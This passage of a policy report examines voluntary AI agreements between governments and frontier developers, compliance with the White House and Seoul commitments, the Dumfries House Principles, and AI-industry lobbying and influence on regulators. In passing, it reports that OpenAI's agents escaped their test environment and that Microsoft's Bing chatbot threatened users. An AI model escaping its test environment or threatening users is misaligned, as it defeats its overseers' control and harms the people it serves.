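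Researchers can't repeat the Vietnamese experiment on frontier developers, because they would learn little from dividing five companies into three groups. There is also little reason to expect the same result. The small firms in Vietnam seem to have responded to being consulted at all, while the heads of frontier developers already meet ministers and sign memoranda with them. The closest equivalents in AI are the many ordinary companies that build products on other companies' models and will have to follow whatever rules emerge. A government that wants consultation to improve compliance would probably achieve more by writing to them than by arranging another meeting with Anthropic or OpenAI.

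## Written agreements and whether companies kept them

Between February 2025 and June 2026, the British and Australian governments signed at least eight memoranda with companies that build AI models or supply the chips and cloud services behind them. An informal promise works only if each party can notice when the other breaks it. A promise to "explore opportunities" is hard to rely on because it is too vague to break easily.

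### What the memoranda contain

The memorandum that the UK government signed with Anthropic in February 2025 set a pattern for the other memoranda. It describes some shared hopes, lists subjects to explore, and ends with a statement that none of it is binding.

DSIT signed two more agreements on 9 June 2025 with Nvidia, the chip designer. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI and Advanced Connectivity* (2025), Nvidia intends to give university researchers software, computing power and training for studying AI in telecoms networks. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI skills* (2025), it intends to support the government's aim of improving the workforce's AI skills over the next five years. The parties left the resources and timelines for both, which are the details anyone could check, to later agreements.

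A week later DSIT published the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025). Cohere, a Canadian developer, agreed to give research fellows on two government programmes access to its latest models. The two sides also plan to exchange good practice on military uses of AI, which might include "informing the development of policy positions". The memorandum doesn't specify whose positions, or on what. If Cohere hopes to sell to the armed forces, such advice is close to lobbying.

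The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is the most tentative of these agreements. Almost everything specific in it follows the word "may", which appears five times. OpenAI may take part in AI Growth Zones, areas the government has set aside for data centres, and may develop a new programme for sharing technical information with UK AISI.

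Less than five months later, Google DeepMind agreed to more. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company will exchange technical information with UK AISI about what frontier models can do, including signs that AI progress is speeding up. It will also give the institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models. The memorandum doesn't define "priority", so the company could presumably comply by giving a day's access or a month's, but officials would notice if the access stopped. The memorandum also includes a sales pitch, with Google exploring a "Gemini for Government" offer to departments, named after its AI model.

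Australia's first memorandum of this kind was also with Anthropic. In the text the Australian Government (2026) published on 1 April, the parties plan to hold technical exchanges with the country's AI Safety Institute and to forecast the infrastructure that frontier AI will need in the region. Anthropic also promised to align its Australian operations with the government's expectations for data centres. This promise is firmer than most of the British ones because the government had already set out those expectations and can check what the company does against them.

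Australia signed another memorandum in June. Tarre (2026), in *Microsoft & Australia sign digital resilience deal*, reported that the minister for cyber security and the president of Microsoft Global Affairs signed it in Canberra, and that it covers secure cloud services, cyber security, AI and the protection of critical infrastructure. More may follow, and the Australian government suggests four areas to companies that want an arrangement: safety research, investment in infrastructure, support for Australian AI businesses, and training. Only safety research concerns the risks of AI.

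| Agreement | Duration | Main topics | Closest thing to a measurable deliverable | Technical access | Later purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK and Anthropic, 13 February 2025 | Not stated | Public services, security research, science, supply chains | None | Continued research with UK AISI | Not prejudiced |
| UK and Nvidia (telecoms), 9 June 2025 | Left to later agreements | AI in mobile networks | Tools for a group of universities | Nvidia's platform and computing power, for researchers | Not prejudiced |
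| UK and Nvidia (skills), 9 June 2025 | Left to later agreements | Training and education | Better skills within five years, with no number of people | Training materials | Not prejudiced |
| UK and Cohere, 16 June 2025 | Not stated | Public services, talent, security, defence | Latest models for research fellows | Possible research with UK AISI | Not prejudiced |
| UK and OpenAI, 21 July 2025 | Not stated | Adoption, data centres, security | None | Possible information-sharing programme | Not prejudiced |
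| UK and Google DeepMind, 11 December 2025 | 36 months | Public services, science, security | Priority access to named scientific tools for UK researchers | Priority access to frontier models for UK AISI | No advantage or disadvantage |
| Australia and Anthropic, 1 April 2026 | Not stated | Safety, economic effects, energy, start-ups | Operations in line with data-centre expectations | Exchanges with the AI Safety Institute | No preference in purchasing, grants or regulation |

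None of these seven agreements has a review clause, though even an informal memorandum can include one. The Technology Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States, which Google DeepMind's memorandum commits the company to supporting, is itself a memorandum. The business news site Verdict reports that the two governments agreed in that deal to convene a ministerial working group within six months, hold a formal review within a year, and repeat the review annually.

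All seven agreements left later purchases open. The early British texts do this in one sentence, which is garbled in the Anthropic and OpenAI versions: "It does not prejudice against future procurement decisions." The Google DeepMind clause is much more careful. Under it, signing will neither help nor harm the company in any competition, and neither side intends to do anything that would create a conflict of interest in a later purchase. Australia's clause is the best because it also rules out favours in grants and regulatory decisions, and a developer may care more about light regulation than about a contract to supply a ministry. But whatever the clause, a company keeps its knowledge of a department's needs, which will help it write a better bid.

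### The minister's answer

On 9 March 2026 an MP asked DSIT whether it had agreed "specific, measurable deliverables" with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind under their memoranda. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, replied nine days later by pointing to the published texts and giving examples of work under way. He said Anthropic was developing the GOV.UK assistant, and OpenAI was working with the Ministry of Justice to support businesses with AI innovation. He added that UK AISI was helping the companies find weaknesses in their models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed dozens before release.

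Narayan did not name any agreed deliverable, probably because there were none. A minister with a list of targets would have had every reason to present it.

The examples do not show much about the memoranda either. The GOV.UK assistant came out of a tender, and the security work, though valuable, was already under way before the memoranda. Anthropic and DSIT agreed in their memorandum to "continue" their research collaboration, and OpenAI's memorandum refers to an "existing partnership" with the institute.

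A memorandum could specify what each side will contribute, even though, as officials could rightly reply, nobody can specify the results of research in advance. It could state how many weeks before release the institute will see a model, how often the two sides will meet, and when they will publish an account of what they did.

### The White House commitments of 2023

The British memoranda require so little that scoring compliance with them would not be useful. The best evidence on whether companies keep written promises to a government comes from the United States. In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

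The companies promised to test their models for dangers and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals the weights has the model. Other commitments covered rewards for outsiders who report flaws, labels for AI-made images and sound, public reports on each model, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so at first it applied to no model the public could use. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

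*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each of 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the eight commitments. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Press reports and leaks did not count. The researchers read company blogs, technical papers and policies, and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed.

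Two members of Wang's team separately scored every company on every indicator and had to justify each score with a quotation. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest. Two people who handed out about half the points at random would agree roughly half the time, so this level of agreement is respectable but not impressive. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

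The average score was 53%, or 256 of 480 points. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of its 30 points, and Apple lowest, with four, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-made images and sound | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% |
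| Test models for dangers | 3 | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 23% |

The score in the top row is inflated because half of the companies made no models that produce images or sound, and most of those companies still received full marks for labelling such material. Without this commitment, the overall average falls to 47%.

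The bottom row needs a different kind of correction, because the paper gives two averages for protecting model weights, 17% in the introduction and 22.9% in the results. The whole difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company. The 22.9% average comes from the score table, where Palantir meets all three indicators and ten companies meet none, while the 17% average counts Palantir as an eleventh company on zero. Only the scores in the table produce the reported overall average of 53.3%. But Wang and colleagues write that no company earned full marks for protecting its weights, so they may have revised Palantir's score in one place and not in another. Changing Palantir's score to zero would lower the overall average only slightly, to 52.7%.

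The indicator most relevant to strategic dialogue is whether a company shares non-public information with the government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the 16 companies, met it. Wang and colleagues did not count selling AI systems to the government, testifying to Congress or answering an investigation. All 16 companies belonged to a consortium that the US AI Safety Institute had set up, but they found no evidence that members gave the government non-public information through it.

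This figure could be too low or too high. It could be too low because only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required the companies to publish anything, and a company may have no right to reveal what it has told a government. A developer that secretly briefed officials every week would score zero, the same as one that never contacted them. The figure could be too high because OpenAI and Anthropic earned their points by signing memoranda that gave the US institute access to their models. The memoranda prove that a channel existed, but not how much the parties used it.

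We also can't tell from the scores whether the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would surely have done anyway to attract customers. None met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology, which earns a company nothing. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%. The White House had written the commitments with developers like the members in mind, and then asked companies that mostly did not train models to protect model weights too. The gap could come from that, or from the members taking their promises more seriously.

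Companies also tended to judge their own compliance generously. Meta said it had met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted that material under public reporting instead. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security flaws, but did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues recommend that each company publish a report six months after signing that lists what it did under each commitment. The White House could have asked for such reports in 2023 without any new law.

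### What became of the Seoul promises

These scores describe the companies at the end of 2024, and every company on the list has since released much stronger models or built on them. A later set of promises is easier to check. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. According to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds, and to release the details before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

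This promise required companies to publish a document by a set date, so anyone could see who had kept it. By late 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that had published nothing of the kind, including the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

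Twelve out of 20 is a fair result for a promise with no penalty for breaking it, but the contents of the frameworks are less encouraging. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Phrases such as "we may consider" earned less than firm commitments.

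A median of 18% is less bad than it sounds, because the standard comes from industries that have had decades to develop their methods. It is fairer to compare the companies with what AI companies have already shown they can do. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

The results on thresholds matter most for the Seoul promise. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. So the companies delivered the document but mostly left out what an outsider would need to tell when they had to stop. Few said who would make that decision, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero.

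The study also has weaknesses. The researchers disclose that SaferAI, where they work, helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. They also judged only what each company had written, so a company's score doesn't show how careful it is in practice. For example, xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, but in July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the thresholds for cyberattack skills. In August xAI published the final framework without the thresholds.

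### Weaker promises from stronger companies

The newest ratings, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), suggest that the leading companies have since retreated from their promise to stop. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no full safety framework more than a year after the Seoul deadline.

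The Future of Life Institute campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023, so it is unlikely to grade leniently. Its panel's highest overall grade was a C+, which went to Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The highest grade for safety frameworks alone was a B-, according to the institute's summary. But the evidence for the companies' retreat on pausing is in their own published policies, so it does not depend on the institute's grades.

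The companies argue that a developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival, in which case the pause has made nobody safer. This is a serious point, but it was just as true in May 2024, when the same companies agreed not to deploy models whose risks they could not keep within bounds. Since then, models have become more valuable, so companies give up more by keeping that promise. If every company waits for the others to stop first, the condition for stopping may never be met. Stelling and colleagues warned of this when they found several companies measuring their risks against those of competitors.

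### Do soft agreements build trust or replace rules?

Defenders of voluntary agreements can argue that they are faster than legislation. UK AISI has tested models from several leading developers without a law requiring the companies to hand anything over. Companies can also try different methods before a legislature picks one, and they can follow the same promises in several countries at once. Lawyers tend to make companies cautious when a document carries penalties, so companies may be more candid in a voluntary one.

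Voluntary promises can also become law. Under California's SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework and can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate it. Companies can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice that also requires a safety framework. Both build on the kind of framework that companies had begun to publish voluntarily. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that in 2024 Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, welcomed the Seoul promises and said that formal regulation would have to back them up.

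Critics fear that the regulation meant to replace voluntary commitments will never come. Wang and colleagues point out that a signing ceremony can make a company appear to be acting when it has changed nothing. A minister who has just stood next to the chief executive may also feel less need to legislate. In 2023, the companies told the White House that they would keep their commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. More than three years later, Congress was still preparing to debate such regulation. According to Axios's account of the 2026 index, the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a durable replacement.

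Neither side can prove its case from the scores, because nobody knows what companies or legislators would have done without the agreements. Judging by the record, the useful agreements gave a public institute with technical staff a reason to keep coming back, or produced a document that a legislature could later enforce. Promises that did neither mostly described what the company already planned to do.

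### The Dumfries House Principles

No public authority backs the most recent set of promises. In September 2026 King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, his estate in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions among leaders, then ran further confidential talks. On 4 December it published ten principles at a reception in Buckingham Palace. According to the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), contributors included participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon.

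It is not clear that any company has promised anything. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites the BBC for the claim that the companies are signatories, but adds that it is unclear whether the principles are binding. The foundation refers only to participants, and Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that there is no list of signatories and no means of enforcement. LaCasse's headline also overstates the British government's role. Faisal writes that Narayan attended the September meeting and Andy Burnham went to the reception, but neither committed the government to a role in carrying out the principles.

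The principles are worded too vaguely to be scored the way Wang and colleagues scored the White House commitments. One principle, as The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports, is that prudence at the frontier is common sense. That is an opinion, and a company can hold it without doing anything. Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) quotes another, that AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design". The principles also require that humans always be in control. This requirement is closer to testable, since OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environment only two months before the King's first meeting. But the principles don't specify how to decide whether a repeat would be a breach, or who would decide. The Joint Commitment, which six companies signed at the White House that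 September, at least has deadlines for some of its promises.

The case for the principles has to rest on the talks that produced them. For almost three months, rival companies discussed the dangers of their own products with people from government, universities and charities. The King spoke of "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement". Few others could have brought them together. Andrew Rogoyski, of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI, told the Associated Press that Buckingham Palace has a certain cachet and that Britain benefits from not being one of the two countries leading the AI race. If the participants now find it easier to call one another in an emergency, that would be more valuable than the text, but outsiders can't tell whether they do because the talks were confidential.

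The Straits Times reports that Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, praised the initiative for looking "beyond regulation" to deeper questions about human values. These are good questions, but a company that would rather not discuss regulation has a reason to prefer them. So far the principles do not seem to have made the government complacent about AI's risks. Four days before the reception, Burnham warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

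Public statements like these do give critics something to quote. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, said at the launch that AI companies must ensure "that safety sets the pace of progress". Journalists can repeat that to OpenAI the next time it releases a model early. The Ditchley Foundation could strengthen the principles just by writing to each company, asking it to sign them and then, in December 2027, to list what it has done differently.

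## Who is heard: meetings, lobbying and public comments

The Dumfries House talks were confidential, but governments publish some records of their contacts with AI companies. These records show who gets a hearing and how much they spend to get one, but most contain almost nothing about what anyone said.

### What each record captures

British departments publish lists, usually every quarter, of the outside organisations their ministers and most senior officials have met. Each entry gives the date, the organisation and the purpose, often in a phrase as short as "to discuss AI". The lists would not normally include everyday contact between UK AISI's researchers and a developer's engineers.

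In the European Union's lobbying register, companies, charities and lobbying firms themselves declare roughly what they spend each year on influencing EU institutions and which laws they are tracking. Members of the European Commission and its senior officials also publish records of their meetings with these organisations.

American companies that employ lobbyists report to Congress every quarter. They disclose their total lobbying spending, the subjects they lobbied on, the names of their lobbyists, and the chambers of Congress and agencies those lobbyists contacted, but not which officials they met or what they asked for. The law counts people as lobbyists only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work for a client, so a chief executive who meets the president twice a year can go unnamed in the reports. The law also exempts written answers to an official's request for specific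 information, which would cover a good deal of strategic dialogue.

Unlike meetings and lobbying, public comments are open for anyone to read in full. They are written replies to formal consultations on American rules, and an agency must consider them before it issues a final rule.

Amazon's lobbying report for the last quarter of 2025 shows how little detail the ordinary records contain. According to Spotlight PA (2026), the company disclosed more than $4 million of lobbying on issues that included "data centers", "grid modernization" and "energy production". "Grid modernization" could mean that Amazon wanted taxpayers to pay for new power lines, or permission to pay for them itself and connect sooner. Companies also don't have to break down their spending by issue, so the report doesn't show how much of the total Amazon spent on lobbying about AI.

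Anthropic's lobbying report for the second quarter of 2026 is no more informative. Its subjects included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, and the company's lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and White House officials, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Anthropic has publicly argued for tight controls on chip exports and Nvidia has argued against them, but both companies' lobbying would be listed under "export controls".

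### Who spends what

Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the same months, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news division of the watchdog group POGO.

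The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* gives separate figures for the three companies in the previous quarter. These add up to $4.4 million, but POGO's growth rate implies about $6.1 million. The two totals were evidently counted differently, so they can't be combined into a single series. For some other companies, the table below uses older figures from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) and TipRanks' summary of that article.

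| Organisation | Main role in AI | Federal lobbying in the quarter | Quarter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Developer | $5.9 million | July–September 2026 | Gold |
| Oracle | Cloud company | $2 million | April–June 2026 | The Next Web |
| Anthropic | Developer | $1.97 million | April–June 2026 | The Next Web |
| Nvidia | Chip designer | $1.25 million | April–June 2026 | The Next Web |
| OpenAI | Developer | $1.2 million | April–June 2026 | The Next Web |
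| Amazon | Cloud company and investor | Over $4 million | October–December 2025 | Spotlight PA |
| Google | Developer | $3.6 million | July–September 2025 | Axios |
| Microsoft | Cloud company and investor | $2 million | July–September 2025 | Axios |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Venture capital firm | Over $1 million | July–September 2025 | TipRanks |

The largest companies also lobby about taxes, privacy and online safety, so their total spending overstates how much they lobby about AI. The growth in Anthropic's spending is a better measure because AI is its only business. Anthropic spent $210,000 on lobbying in all of 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, and more than nine times as much in one quarter of 2026.

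Companies have much more access to policymakers than other groups do. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) cites counts showing that in 2023, industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI and accounted for 77% of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials registered. Civil society groups, universities and others accounted for the rest.

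Small companies are the hardest to find in these records. A start-up without a lobbyist doesn't appear in the American lobbying reports, even if it has something to say. In August 2026, US officials also left smaller labs out of a briefing for developers.

### What businesses put in writing

The balance is very different in public comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,664 comments on possible US rules for AI. Businesses submitted only 709 of them (27%), with trade associations counted separately.

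They wanted to know whether companies were using the comments for "information capture". This is a form of regulatory capture, in which public decisions come to serve the industry that officials are supposed to oversee. In information capture, companies achieve this by supplying so much technical material that they dominate what officials know. If companies were doing this through comments, business comments should contain an unusual amount of evidence.

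The researchers searched the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, for AI terms. They kept 40 files from ten agencies in which the agency had asked for comments and later responded with a report, guidance or something similar. The files held 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped the 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, about four-fifths of which came from individuals. They then removed mass-campaign duplicates and files without usable text.

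They used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract sentences that cited a source, along with the source itself. In comments that people had also marked up by hand, the model found between 81% and 90% of each type of citation, and about four-fifths of what it extracted was correct. They then sorted the sources into research articles, legal citations, government documents and websites.

Long comments cite more sources than short ones, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how many sources each group would cite in a comment of typical length. The estimate for a business was about four. The last column below shows that figure multiplied by each group's ratio.

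| Commenter | Citations relative to a business | 95% confidence interval | Sources in a typical-length comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 1.74–3.32 | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 1.83–2.95 | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 1.29–3.59 | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 1.33–2.08 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1.00 | – | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.48–0.79 | 2.5 |

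Businesses mostly cited websites. University comments cited research articles about eight times as often as business comments of the same length.

Businesses also cited less research than civil society organisations or universities in total, before any adjustment for comment length. They cited 748 research works, compared with 1,302 for civil society organisations and 1,146 for universities, although they filed more comments than any other group. Adding the 443 works that trade associations cited still leaves industry behind civil society. The unadjusted totals matter because a company with a large staff can write more, and holding length constant could hide this source of information capture. In this model, doubling a comment's length multiplies its expected citations by about 2.4, so a business that wrote twice as much as a university would cite about as many sources.

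Thirty-eight organisations accounted for 55% of commenters' citations of their own work. Only 10 of them were businesses. The others were 13 civil society organisations, 9 universities and 6 trade associations.

So companies do not seem to be capturing AI policy by submitting large amounts of evidence in public comments. We can't infer anything from this about private meetings. A company that can call the official drafting a rule has little need to cite evidence in its comment, so a comment with few citations may come from a company with no influence or from one with plenty. The study also counted citations, which can miss what a company knows, because a developer can't cite test results it hasn't published. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure the comments' effect, because many of the files have not led to a rule.

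### What insiders said about the private channels

Wei and colleagues asked people who follow AI policy closely how companies influence it. In January and February 2024, they held 17 online interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each. The interviewees were one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics and other researchers, six people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations, and four staff members of European think tanks. The researchers chose people for their expertise, using published lists, searches and referrals, and did not approach anyone who was then working for a company that developed general-purpose AI. They showed interviewees a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy. Two of the researchers independently coded the transcripts.

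Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. It means influencing which questions officials consider, for example by telling them that regulation would let China win the AI race, or by offering a company's own safety policy as the model for a law. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings, panels and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, industry's influence on academic research in 10, and companies choosing which information to release in 9. The high status of technology executives and industry's influence on the media each came up in 7.

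Only one expert mentioned information overload, the tactic of sending officials more information than they can assess. This fits what Tran's team later found in the comments.

Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. They feared weak rules, or none, more than strict rules that would shut out new competitors. Because the interviewers supplied the list of channels, the counts show which channels experts considered important, not how often companies used them or whether they worked. The sample also included no one who represented companies in the private meetings.

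AI lobbying has changed since early 2024. Donations and gifts came up as an important channel of influence in only four interviews, but political groups funded by the AI industry have since spent tens of millions of dollars on American elections. One expert said developers weren't trying to use regulation to keep rivals out, because their products weren't yet a commercial success. Their products have since succeeded commercially, and some members of Congress accuse Anthropic of using regulation to keep rivals out.

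*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) extends the list of channels to 27 "patterns" of capture. It identifies 249 cases that fit these patterns in 100 news articles about the negotiation of the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. Claims such as "regulation stifles innovation" were among the most common. The catalogue is useful, but its definition of capture is too broad to settle whether capture has happened, because a company's claim that regulation stifles innovation may be true or may influence no one.

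### Investors, elections and changes of job

Investors can also seek influence through campaign funding. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. One of Wei's interviewees said that many elected officials took the announcement as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

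The firm also backs Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are American campaign groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they stay independent of candidates. When it launched, the network expected to raise $100 million from AI executives and investors, according to the Brennan Center, a legal research institute. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes its aims as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who push for them.

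Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour regulation, the New York Post reported (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). The donation contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a non-profit called the Alliance for Secure AI Action and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic's critics doubt its motives. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, told the Post that a company benefits from regulation that hinders its competitors.

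The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on a single candidate, according to an analysis by The Intercept that Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises. The candidate was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill, and he lost. The Intercept also found that Leading the Future had passed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this breaks disclosure rules.

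The general election went badly for the industry. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that candidates backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with results by the next morning. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing sides and $28.3 million on the winning ones. Much of this was probably crypto money, since The Intercept found in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. But Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans the AI groups supported also lost.

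The money still matters to strategic dialogue despite these losses. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores may hesitate to write a similar bill, even if political advertising rarely decides a race. Some gifts also go directly to people in power. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million to President Trump's political action committee. No record shows whether such a gift makes an official more willing to talk to OpenAI.

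People also move between government and industry. Two of Wei's interviewees independently brought up Cédric O, a former senior French official known as a critic of technology companies. He co-founded Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from requirements. In Washington, the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI forums. This may be a coincidence, since Microsoft is large enough to get two seats without help.

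George Osborne was Britain's Chancellor of the Exchequer before he worked for OpenAI. Others have moved from industry into government, including David Sacks, a venture investor who became an adviser to President Trump, and the former OpenAI governance head who helps to lead UK AISI. A testing institute needs people who know how developers work, and most of those people have worked for one. The risk of a conflict of interest is greatest when officials expect to return to industry, because a future employer is watching how they treat it.

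### The argument that this amounts to capture

Put together, the evidence suggests the following argument.

1. Officials know less than developers do about frontier models, so they ask the developers.
2. Developers want particular decisions, and choose what to tell officials accordingly.
3. Officials hear from developers much more often than from people with other interests, and some have a job or an election to think about.
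4. Officials therefore come to see the problem as developers see it.
5. Their decisions then favour developers at the public's expense.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that policymakers who know they lack expertise seek it from others, and that the dominant technology companies that supply it have interests of their own. The counts of lobbyists and meetings support the first half of step 3, but there is little evidence for step 4 beyond interviews.

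Step 5 is the weakest. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, capture requires that industry influence caused an outcome against the public interest. Their interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so the interviewees would often disagree about whether an outcome was bad, let alone what had caused it.

Defenders of close contact reply that officials have no alternative, because a ministry that refused to meet developers for fear of capture would know less about unreleased models and write worse rules. Wei and colleagues partly agree, calling some industry participation inevitable and desirable. Officials who shut developers out would still face pressure from other groups. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the interests of lawyers, media companies, healthcare and many other established groups, which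 could also try to capture a regulator.

The reply is right about facts but doesn't extend to policy. A developer is the best source on how its model performed in a test last week, but it has no special knowledge of how much risk the public should accept or who should pay for new power lines. Officials also don't have to rely on what companies volunteer. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments should first pass rules that produce evidence, because companies otherwise publish what suits them. Its example is Microsoft, which never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. The industry's demand for proof of harm before regulation is awkward because companies hold much of the relevant evidence.

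### How to tell influence from persuasion

When an official changes a decision after a company complains, the company may have been right. It used undue influence, rather than persuasion, if the official would have rejected the same reasons from someone else.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, whom Tran and colleagues cite, has argued that a rule can match an industry's wishes without that establishing regulatory capture. An agency's reference to a company's comment when explaining a rule doesn't establish capture either. Tran and colleagues also describe Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love suggests that agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect themselves in court.

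Better evidence would start with dated drafts of a decision and notes of what each visitor asked for between drafts. Researchers could then look for cases in which a university and a company made the same argument, but officials ignored it in the university's comment and adopted it after the company's visit. In those cases, access probably mattered more than the argument. Researchers could also check the company's factual claims a year later to see whether officials had been persuaded by a good reason or misled. For example, an official might have delayed a testing rule because a developer said the tests would take six months, when a competent outsider could have run them in two weeks.

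The White House's decision to postpone the June order after companies objected shows why such records are needed. The objections may have exposed a real flaw in the draft, or officials may have given way to companies they did not want to offend. A lobbying report that lists "AI safety standards" does not show which happened. A note of each meeting, published a year later when most secrets about a model are out of date, would at least let outsiders compare what the companies asked for with what they got.

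## What joint testing of models has produced

Joint testing is the easiest part of strategic dialogue to observe because tests leave more evidence than meetings do. A test produces a result, sometimes leads to a fix, and is occasionally described in a published account, although much of what testers and developers tell each other stays private.

### The agreements

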